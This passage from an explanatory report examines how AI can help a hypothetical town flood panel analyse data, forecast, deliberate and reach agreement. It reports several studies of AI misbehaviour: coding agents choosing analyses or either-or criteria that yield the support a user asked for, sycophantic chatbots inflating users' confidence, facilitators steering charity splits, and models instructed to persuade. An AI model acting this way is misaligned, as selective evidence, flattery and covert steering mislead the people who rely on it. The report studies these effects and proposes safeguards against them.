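Suppose the panel wants to know whether flood walls reduced losses in other towns. Before anyone opens the data, the panel lists six analyses, which apply each of three measures of loss first to all 40 towns and then to just those on similar rivers. It also agrees in writing to report that walls reduced losses only if at least four of the six analyses show a statistically significant reduction. Otherwise, it will report that the data don't show a reduction. The AI then runs the analyses and gets the hypothetical results below.

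| Analysis | Difference in towns with walls | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Insured losses, all towns | −18% | Yes |
| Insured losses, similar rivers | −9% | No |
| Losses per home, all towns | −15% | Yes |
| Losses per home, similar rivers | −6% | No |
| Homes flooded, all towns | −4% | No |
| Homes flooded, similar rivers | +3% | No |

Two of the six meet the standard, so the panel reports that the data don't show a reduction. Without the rule, an AI asked to find support could write that "five of six analyses found lower losses in towns with walls", or that "insured losses were 18% lower". Both statements are true, and either would probably persuade a busy reader.

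The rule has to specify the analyses as well as the threshold. If walls made no difference, each analysis would still have about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant reduction by luck. With six independent analyses, the chance of at least one such result is 14%. With 50, which is close to the average for a Claude Code run, it is 72%. The real chances would be lower because analyses of the same towns overlap, but they would still rise with each additional analysis. A rule that can be met by a reduction in "either insured losses or homes flooded" creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Codex used such either-or rules in one run under the ordinary instructions and in five when told to find support.

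A person should apply the rule, which here means counting to two. The panel should also publish all six results, because a strict rule can miss a real benefit with data from only 40 towns. If the rule isn't met, the panel can conclude only that a benefit was not shown, which is a much weaker claim than that walls don't work.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is the easiest of the three tasks to grade because a forecast can be checked against what happens. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

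Suppose a panel member gives a 20% chance that the river will overflow before the end of March. If it stays within its banks, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If it overflows, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

The scoring rewards people for giving the probability they actually believe. A member who thinks the chance is 20% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by saying so. Claiming to be certain that the river won't overflow would worsen the expected score to 0.20, and hedging at 50% would worsen it to 0.25. A single result is weak evidence of skill, because events that a perfect forecaster puts at 20% still happen one time in five. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, because some questions are easier than others.

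*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting in which lower scores are better. Members of the public scored 0.121, while superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096. The best language model scored 0.136 without access to a human crowd's forecast.

### AI against human forecasters in 2026

AI has improved a great deal since then. The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten experienced forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and bots that automatically research questions and submit forecasts. In spring 2026, the Pros and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions about future events, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative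 score means the Pros did better.

The bot team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports a score of −0.26. If the bot and pro teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. But the contests have too few questions to rule out a modest advantage for either side. Individual pros still did better at the very top, taking the first four places in the summer and six of the first ten.

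The best bots also do more than an ordinary chatbot. The winning bot ran several searches in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. In spring, Metaculus entered dozens of its own simple bots, which gave a model a standard prompt and usually a news summary. None reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty. A panel member who types a question into a chatbot will probably get a less accurate forecast than the headline result suggests, although newer models may have narrowed that gap.

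In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with people who last took part two years earlier. The company has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus contest avoids the problem because both teams forecast at the same time.

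Another objection concerns the ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price indicates a probability. The institute regards these questions as a better test of judgment because they often concern one-off events. But Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line* that forecasters were given the market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 scored worse than that price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. The top AI system and the superforecasters came closest, so their near tie may mostly show that both avoided changing the market price when it was already good.

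AI now does very well in Metaculus's seasonal cups, where bots and people compete on one leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the forecasting company Preseen's AI came third in the spring cup, and that by August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, though he cautions that the cups are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. A year earlier, he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks its main advantage is that it can do a week's research in half an hour, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on past cases. It is still sometimes overconfident and misses connections that people see.

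### Does AI help make people's forecasts more alike?

A panel is more likely to have its members consult an AI than to have an AI make the forecasts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports a randomized trial of this in late 2023, in which 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second used the same model instructed to reason badly, by ignoring past frequencies and being overconfident. The control group used a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

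People's errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the bad one. It is odd that bad advice helped as much as good advice. This was largely due to one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many people apparently confused with the price of Bitcoin, so the researchers repeated the analysis without that question. The table shows errors on their standardized scale, where lower is better.

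| | Average person's error | Error of the group's median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Bad assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The bad assistant made the average person more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group's median, probably because more people were wrong in the same direction. The good assistant did not harm the median. The researchers conclude that AI help has no consistent effect on group accuracy, which is fair because they chose this comparison after seeing the data and it rests on five questions. But the trial shows why a panel can't judge an AI by whether each member's forecasts improve.

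The trial measured accuracy, not how much people's forecasts varied. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for wider effects in Metaculus's human forecasts on 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The forecasts moved slightly toward those AI models would have made, but no more than the actual outcomes could explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro also found no loss of variance in the crowd's forecast from question to question, but this doesn't show whether forecasters disagreed with one another any less. So there is no good evidence yet on whether AI help makes people's forecasts more alike, and any such effect would probably appear last among experienced forecasters.

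Consulting several models may add less than it seems to. On 568 questions, Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from different companies. Averaging three forecasts whose errors are equally large and correlated at 0.77 reduces the expected squared error by only about 15%. At a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range Spiro cites for people, the reduction would be 53%. However, the 0.77 figure overstates how alike the models' reasoning was, because forecasts of the same events are measured against the same outcomes. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reasoned differently. A fair comparison between models and people would need human forecasts on the same questions.

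Other results suggest that using different models does help. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts improved when three different models reviewed each other's work, but not when three copies of one model did. But adding weak forecasters can make a team's forecasts worse. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the ten best.

The evidence on combining people with AI is mixed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested predictions of which new ventures would succeed, and averaging the best human's predictions with the best model's gave a worse ranking than the model alone. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes an earlier study in which combining human expertise with AI predictions gave more accurate estimates of how long tasks would take. It also describes a large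 retail experiment in which automated AI forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast covered a short period. Combining the two should help most when each has information the other lacks, as when a resident who has watched the river for forty years may well know something about it that isn't in any model's data.

Each panel member should therefore write down a probability before seeing the AI's, and the panel should keep both on file. The panel can't wait twenty years to score a forecast of a one-in-twenty flood, but it can score forecasts about whether the river will pass a certain mark this spring or whether bids for the wall will come in under budget. De Neufville also argues that a single probability is of limited use to decision-makers, who need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds. The panel could ask the AI how the risk would change if the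 farmer upstream drained the meadow, then have a hydrologist check the answer.

### Arguments that no quick test can settle

The panel has to judge some of its most important disagreements on argument, because they are about neither data nor forecasts that anyone can check in time. One example is whether a wall would encourage risky building over fifty years, which is partly a factual question. If an AI ranks the arguments, nobody will find out soon whether it ranked them well.

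Researchers can compare an AI's judgments with those of experts instead. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. That score is about 55 of the 92 pairs, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Since this was the best of several models, even its small advantage over guessing is uncertain.

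Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). A model that forecasts or analyzes data well may not judge a research plan well. One likely reason is that developers can easily train models on problems with answers a computer can check.

However, the labels are opinions, and judging by the human figure, qualified people disagree with them nearly a quarter of the time. A model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right. Proposals for AI safety research are also very different from flood defenses. Still, the result is a good reason not to let an AI's ranking settle a dispute. The panel would do better to ask the AI for the assumptions behind each argument, or for cases where a similar argument proved wrong, because members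 can check those.

### What sycophancy does to judgment

Models also tend to agree with what their users seem to believe or want, which is known as sycophancy. In the immigration study, merely stating a belief had little effect on the coding agents' verdicts, perhaps because the agents had data to work from. A model discussing a disputed argument has fewer constraints.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement can mislead even a careful person. Someone who sees only examples chosen to fit their current theory becomes more confident with each one, but can't learn from them that the theory is wrong. The researchers tested this with 557 people, using a version of a classic puzzle. In the original, people are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and have to discover it. Many guess "even numbers going up by two",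 try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and become sure. The rule is any increasing numbers, and trying 1, 2, 7 would have shown them that their guess was too narrow.

In the experiment, an ordinary AI model hindered discovery and inflated people's confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic, without needing to say anything false. People who received examples chosen without regard to their theory found the rule five times as often. A panel member who asks for "examples of walls that worked" could be misled by true examples in the same way.

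Sycophancy can affect political opinions too. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot left people more extreme and more certain in their views, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. A one-sided choice of facts caused most of the change, so removing the flattery would not be enough. Participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the challenging one heavily biased, so a panel can't rely on its members to notice the problem.

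*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI responds to personal disputes. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the AI again, so companies that train models on user ratings have little incentive to fix this. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterward, not what they went on to do.

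Sycophancy can harm a group's reasoning by making members more confident in their views, even if the views themselves don't change. Suppose the three members who estimated that a repeat flood would reach 40, 70 and 100 homes each discuss their estimate with an agreeable AI the night before the meeting. All three may keep their estimates but arrive far more confident in them. The member who said 40 would then be less likely to listen to the one who said 100. The group couldn't detect this from the average or spread of the estimates, because neither would have changed.

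Members can reduce the risk by leaving their own opinions out of the question. "What happened to losses in towns that built walls?" is better than "Why are walls the best option?" When members ask an AI to compare two arguments, they can submit the pair in both orders and ignore any preference that changes with the order. The chair can also have a supporter and an opponent of the wall each ask the same AI about the same argument in their own words, then compare the answers. If the AI tells one that the argument is strong and the other that it is weak, the panel has learned nothing about the argument's strength.

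## Running the discussion with AI facilitators and mediators

The flood panel's members now have to talk to each other, and they can use AI before, during or at the end of the discussion. Beforehand, a chatbot can question each member in private, which should help people arrive knowing what they think and how sure they are. During the meeting, an AI facilitator can watch for silent members and unchallenged early favorites, which nobody does in most meetings. At the end, an AI mediator can draft a statement of common ground in seconds and redraft it after members object. Researchers have tested all three uses, mostly on small groups of strangers who typed to each other for a few minutes.

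### Questioning members before they meet

An agreeable chatbot can leave people overconfident. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that asks questions but supplies no facts or opinions. Their 1,173 American participants first read a short, neutral summary of one policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. Some then spent seven minutes with the AI, which asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three, each made up of people who had done the same task.

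To compare the discussions, the researchers adapted the Discourse Quality Index, a scoring scheme for political debate. It rates each message on seven criteria: how much it engages with the conversation, how fully it justifies a position, what kind of justification it offers, whether it shows respect for the groups affected, for other people's demands and for counterarguments, and whether it tries to build agreement. A language model scored the messages, and each group's result was the average score of its relevant messages.

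Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The gain was largest, at 0.38, in groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the 88 groups without opposing views, scores were similar whatever people had done beforehand, though a sample that small could hide a modest effect.

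One weakness is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, both questioned participants and scored their messages. If participants picked up its phrasing, it may have scored their messages higher. The researchers compared its scores with those of a second Google model and checked 108 messages by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The index also measures how people talk, not whether they are right. Suppose a panel member writes, "A wall would protect the houses by the river, but it would push water onto the farms, so I'd support it only if we paid for their damage." This message would score well because it gives reasons, respects the other side and offers a compromise, and it would score just as well if the claim about the farms were false. A member who types only "The farmer upstream would sell the meadow" would probably score poorly, even though that information may help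 the panel more than anything else said that evening.

The AI affected the timing of opinion change more than the total amount. During the seven minutes, 30% of those talking to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those watching the video. The video group then shifted more during the discussion, so total movement was about the same by the end. The distance between a group's most extreme members shrank most after AI reflection, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after the video. A panel that wants independent estimates should therefore collect them before anyone uses the chatbot.

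A shared set of questions can also shape everyone's answers. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* describes a reflection tool that Japanese assemblies have used between an expert's talk and the small-group discussion. One of the tool's developers warns that such a tool can produce coherent views for people and present them as self-expression, which he calls "ventriloquism with good UX". Li, Qian and colleagues caution that commercial chatbots are built to answer questions, so their result doesn't apply to a member who simply opens one at home. The panel would have to write the chatbot's instructions itself and test them on someone first.

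### How an AI facilitator decides when to speak

In the trial by Córdova and colleagues, groups of three chose among three job candidates, with the facts split between members. The AI facilitator decided whether to speak based only on the conversation. Its software checked the chat every ten seconds. If someone had posted, a language model (GPT-5) read the conversation and scored each of three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. If no score exceeded 70, the AI stayed silent. Otherwise, the model drafted a message of under 75 words for the highest-scoring intervention. If anyone had posted in the meantime, the software discarded the draft and started over, so that the AI would not reply to a conversation that had moved on.

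The first intervention was a summary of the facts members had mentioned about each candidate. Its score went up when people discussed several things at once or began to repeat themselves. The second was a nudge to a member who had been silent for eight to ten lines, or who had said that a candidate was strong without saying in what way. The third was a devil's advocate message, used when everyone agreed quickly and nobody had objected. It named the group's favorite and gave reasons to prefer a rival. Each intervention's score went down if the AI had recently used it.

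If three flood panel members settled on the wall within a dozen messages, the devil's advocate score might reach 85 while the other two scores stayed below 50. The AI would then point out that everyone seemed to favor the wall, and would argue for the meadow using what members had already said about it.

With this facilitator, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, although the AI had no information about how the candidates rated. The instructions for the shared version did list the topics on which each member held private information, such as teaching or funding, so the AI could nudge the right person. A real facilitator might not have such a list, but a chair could provide something similar by telling the AI that one member farms upstream and another used to handle insurance claims.

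Even with this help, groups on average mentioned fewer than half of the six private facts their members held between them about the right candidate. Groups without AI mentioned 1.7, groups with a shared facilitator 2.3, and groups whose members each had a private facilitator 1.9. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 could be chance, but groups with private facilitators repeated commonly known facts only about half as often as groups without AI, after adjusting for how much they discussed. Since most groups received a mixture of interventions, the trial can't show which one helped.

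In an earlier hidden-profile experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), AI facilitation got groups to share more information but didn't reliably improve their decisions. The AI facilitator did about as well as participants who took that role. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their better result may come from aiming each intervention at a known cause of failure. That is plausible, but nobody has compared the two designs directly.

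### What the extra agreement was worth

Groups with AI also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice, after adjusting for how much they talked, and they voted unanimously far more often. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, so greater agreement could raise accuracy by itself. Their reported odds of a unanimous vote, combined with the number of correct groups, give the number of groups that were unanimously right, unanimously wrong or split.

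| Outcome, out of 46 groups | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups were right 65% of the time without AI, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one. These differences are too small to mean much. The AI mainly helped divided groups agree, and about three quarters of the additional unanimous groups agreed on the right candidate. This helps when, as in this trial, only a unanimous correct vote earns a bonus. A flood panel that decides by majority might gain less, because some of the 23 split groups probably had two members who were right.

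Unanimous votes rose from 23 without AI to 38 with it, and of those 38, 26 were correct and 12 were wrong. When nobody knows the correct answer, a chair can't tell from the vote which unanimous decisions are right. A chair would naturally find a unanimous panel more convincing than a divided one, but unanimity was no better a sign of accuracy with AI than without it. Córdova and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such a facilitator helps when there is no correct answer or decisive fact to find.

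The panel can guard against this by voting secretly before and after the discussion. If the second vote is unanimous, each member who switched should write down the fact or argument that changed their mind. The panel can then check whether those members learned something, such as a new fact that several of them name, or switched only because "everyone seemed happy with it."

### Steering by a neutral facilitator

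In two experiments, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people in groups of three. The groups held five-minute discussions about how to divide real donations, totaling $7,200, among charities, a question without a right answer. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went. The second experiment, with 225 groups, compared having no facilitator with two kinds of AI facilitator. One mostly summarized the discussion, and the other checked for a list of common problems, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions when it found one.

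Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. This doesn't contradict the hiring trial, because these groups had little room to improve. After the first round's discussion, the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement.

The AI did affect where some of the money went. Groups with the question-asking facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without AI, and groups with the summarizing facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. If the flood panel were dividing $2 million among defenses, a 5.5-point shift would move $110,000. Nobody had told the AI to oppose that charity. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators often repeated the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which made those figures look more official. They had not planned the charity-by-charity analysis in advance,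 so it is stronger evidence that steering can happen than of its usual size.

A chair can reduce this risk by having every member write down a figure before the AI speaks. The AI can then show all the figures together or none of them.

Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But messages were still divided as unevenly among members, and people posted slightly less (14 messages per discussion instead of 15). In the first experiment, two of the three models compared wrote about five times as many words as the three people combined, and participants preferred those two to the briefer one. Participation didn't become more equal in the hiring trial either, although members already contributed fairly evenly. A panel that adopts AI to bring in quiet members should therefore count how often each member speaks and how often others take up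 their points, because members' impressions are unreliable.

### When the dissenter has less power

Unlike strangers in an online chat, a junior council officer on the flood panel may have to contradict the people who decide on promotions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, set up a similar situation with 96 Koreans in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to favor a safe choice and the junior a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus.

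Every group completed one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The researchers expected the channel to make juniors feel safer, since nobody could tell which objections came from a person.

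Instead, juniors felt less safe expressing disagreement with the private channel, averaging 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 without AI. They also felt more marginalized and less satisfied. Interviews suggest two reasons. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," and the junior then had to watch the group ignore an idea that was secretly their own. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on.

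Juniors did better when the AI argued only for itself. Their rating of the overall experience rose from 3.79 to 4.92, and one said it helped not to be the only person who stood out. But they felt no safer, rating safety at 4.08. Neither version gave juniors much power, since about 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. With only 12 juniors using each version, the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop in how safe juniors felt was large and the explanation is believable.

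An AI that openly plays devil's advocate seems worth trying on the flood panel, but one that secretly speaks for a member does not, because it would deceive the other members and weaken the objection. A simpler method is for everyone, including the most senior member, to write down one objection to the leading option before the discussion. The chair can then read them all out as objections from members, so that a single dissenter isn't conspicuous.

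### How the Habermas Machine drafts common ground

A mediator works on text that members have already written. In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), participants never talk to each other directly. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading drafts.

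People rank those drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce new drafts and repeats the simulated election. People then rank the results again and choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Suppose five members of the flood panel have sent in their opinions, and the system is choosing among three drafts. Draft A endorses the wall, draft B endorses the wall if the town compensates farms downstream, and draft C endorses the meadow. The second model predicts that two members would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. In head-to-head comparisons, B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by three to two, so B wins, though only one member puts it first. The Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, always picks a draft that beats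 every other one head to head, and has a further procedure for when none does.

If the model misreads the fifth member and predicts A, B, C, draft A beats each of the others by three votes to two. One wrong prediction has then moved the compromise, B, out of first place. The members' own ranking can correct this only if B is among the drafts they see. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

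The voting rule is also a choice about fairness. An earlier version of the system was tested with several rules, from one that gave everyone's preferences equal weight to one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. A panel using such a system should choose the rule before anyone sees a draft.

### What the 2024 experiments found

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reported the original experiments, which used a language model now several generations old. The 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom, tended to prefer the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were people playing that role for the experiment, and they took several minutes to do what the AI did in seconds. Groups had at most five people, few enough for a human mediator to compete with the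 AI.

Groups were also less divided afterward. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, discussions without a mediator didn't have this effect, and the AI's statements included the minority's position about as well as the human ones did.

The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) points out that people's own opinions were more likely to shift toward the majority's position. Members who opposed the wall could thus see their objections in the final text while their own side lost supporters. Whether that is a problem depends on whether people moved because they learned something from the other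 opinions or simply because they found out that they were outnumbered.

Later work has dealt mostly with scale. An untested proposal from Tessler and colleagues would divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI would find common ground at each table, then among each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one statement against 1,000 opinions. But a reason given by three residents at three different tables could be lost in any of the three rounds of drafting. The designers warn that an AI seeking the approval of very large groups may also produce short, bland statements.

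Two other problems could matter more in a real town than in an experiment. People with money at stake may exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement their way, and the system treats those opinions as sincere. Others may stay away. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. They judged the idea without trying a system as part of the survey.

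### Maps of disagreement

Polis, an online tool that predates these chatbots, also works with hundreds or thousands of people but doesn't produce a joint statement. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who voted alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which all of them support. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI delegates that deliberate for people, describes Polis as showing the "geometry of disagreement".

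Suppose 100 residents vote on three statements about the flood, and the software sorts them into groups of 60 and 40.

| Statement | Agree in first group (60) | Agree in second group (40) | Agree overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall along the riverbank | 54 | 6 | 60% |
| Pay farms downstream for extra damage | 18 | 36 | 54% |
| Send flood warnings by text as soon as the river rises | 48 | 34 | 82% |

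An ordinary poll would show that 60% of residents want a wall. The map shows that nearly all of this support comes from one group, and that the town could start on the text warnings at once. A mediator given the same opinions might write that the town wants better protection at a fair cost to everyone. Most people could endorse that statement, but it would hide the disagreement the panel has to resolve.

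Polis processes votes, not reasons, so it wouldn't show whether the second group opposes the wall because of its cost or the farms. It also can't suggest a compromise that no participant has written. A panel could use Polis early to find where residents disagree, and a mediator later to draft wording on the points where agreement looks possible.

### Does aiming for agreement misunderstand deliberation?

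The abstract of *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* gives the system's goal as "maximizing group approval ratings". Several political theorists think this is the wrong goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement an AI "generator of consensus" can produce. According to Zaghouani, Volpe notes that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the system is named, didn't think discussion should be organized to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system gives people a secondary role. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas distanced himself from the project in April 2025, saying that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name seemed to be used for publicity.

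Part of the objection is that people using the Habermas Machine respond to a draft instead of to each other. In most theories of deliberation, members owe each other reasons, and having to answer someone may change how they see a problem. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, doubts that using the machine counts as deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the experimental results are statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a discussion.

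Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" can mean statements people accept for the purposes of a conversation, rather than consensus. A useful statement might be "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y." They present the AI's drafts as proposals that people can criticize or reject. They also argue that people may be more honest when they don't have to face each other, and participants in the 2024 surveys almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They concede that trust and empathy may suffer when participants are kept apart, but point out that a discussion around one table leaves out nearly everyone the decision affects.

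This counters the claim that an AI mediator must hide disagreement, but it doesn't show that the tested system reveals it. The system learned from people's rankings and ratings, so it will write "we disagree about the wall" only if people tend to approve of such statements. Zaghouani proposes changing the system's objective. Every draft would need a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved. The software would link each clause to the contributions behind it, and test the link by removing a contribution and checking whether the clause changed. Participants could challenge at least three clauses per round. Nobody has yet tried this design on a real group, but a panel could adopt the first part immediately by adding a list of open disagreements to any statement an AI drafts.

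The critics' argument is most persuasive when people's interests conflict. A good draft saves time when two members agree on compensation for the farms but word it differently. But if the farmers would lose their crops while the riverside residents kept their homes, wording that both sides can accept may only postpone the dispute until the town starts to build.

### Whether people lose the skill

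DemocracyNext also worries about what happens to people who rely on these tools repeatedly. It lists seven abilities that people exercise, like muscles, when they deliberate: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. It then borrows a test from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if the ability remains once the tool is gone, as mental arithmetic does after practice with an abacus, and competitive if the ability fades.

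By this test, translation and captions are almost risk-free, because no member would have become a better deliberator by doing without them. A first-draft summary has some downside but may be worthwhile if members then revise it. DemocracyNext is most critical of AI that groups a meeting's ideas into themes and presents the result as what people said. One facilitator called that work "the heart of the process", and others reported that the room lost energy when AI took it over. AI summaries played a smaller part at a 40-person assembly in Luxembourg that worked in seven languages, where a facilitator reviewed them and participants revised them.

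There is little direct evidence for this worry. DemocracyNext cites a study in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading tasks made people perform worse once the help stopped, but they were working alone. DemocracyNext acknowledges that few deliberation tools have gone through Krakauer's test, so its classification rests mostly on reasoning. Córdova and colleagues also worry that groups that get used to their AI facilitator might become worse at organizing themselves, but the groups in their trial met only once, so it couldn't measure this.

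The designers' main reply is that AI can also teach. Tessler and colleagues suggest that it could coach people who struggle to put their views into words, and that human facilitators could use its drafts as raw material. Li, Qian and colleagues designed their chatbot to ask questions so that people would do the reasoning themselves, and its users discussed the policy better afterward without AI. This is limited evidence for complementary use, because the discussion began only minutes after the chatbot session and nobody tested the same people a month later.

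The risk matters less for a flood panel that will meet six times and disband than for a council committee that meets every month for years. Such a committee could hold every third meeting without AI, with a different member facilitating each time, and count how many people speak and how many new facts they raise. If those numbers fall from one unassisted meeting to the next, the committee should give some of the AI's work back to its members.

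## How far AI persuasion can move a group

Nobody told the facilitators and mediators in those trials to argue for an answer, but a company that sells flood walls, a campaign group or a panel member could easily give an AI that instruction. In a typical experiment, one conversation with an AI instructed to persuade moves people's opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Researchers disagree about how much of this effect would remain outside an experiment, and a panel's use of AI falls somewhere between an experiment and everyday life.

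### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average persuasion effect was 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

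The researchers then changed how they built and instructed the models, to see what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
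| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the later training that developers give a base model. Post-training therefore mattered more than size. Small organizations can also do it. An open model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, when a second model picked its replies.

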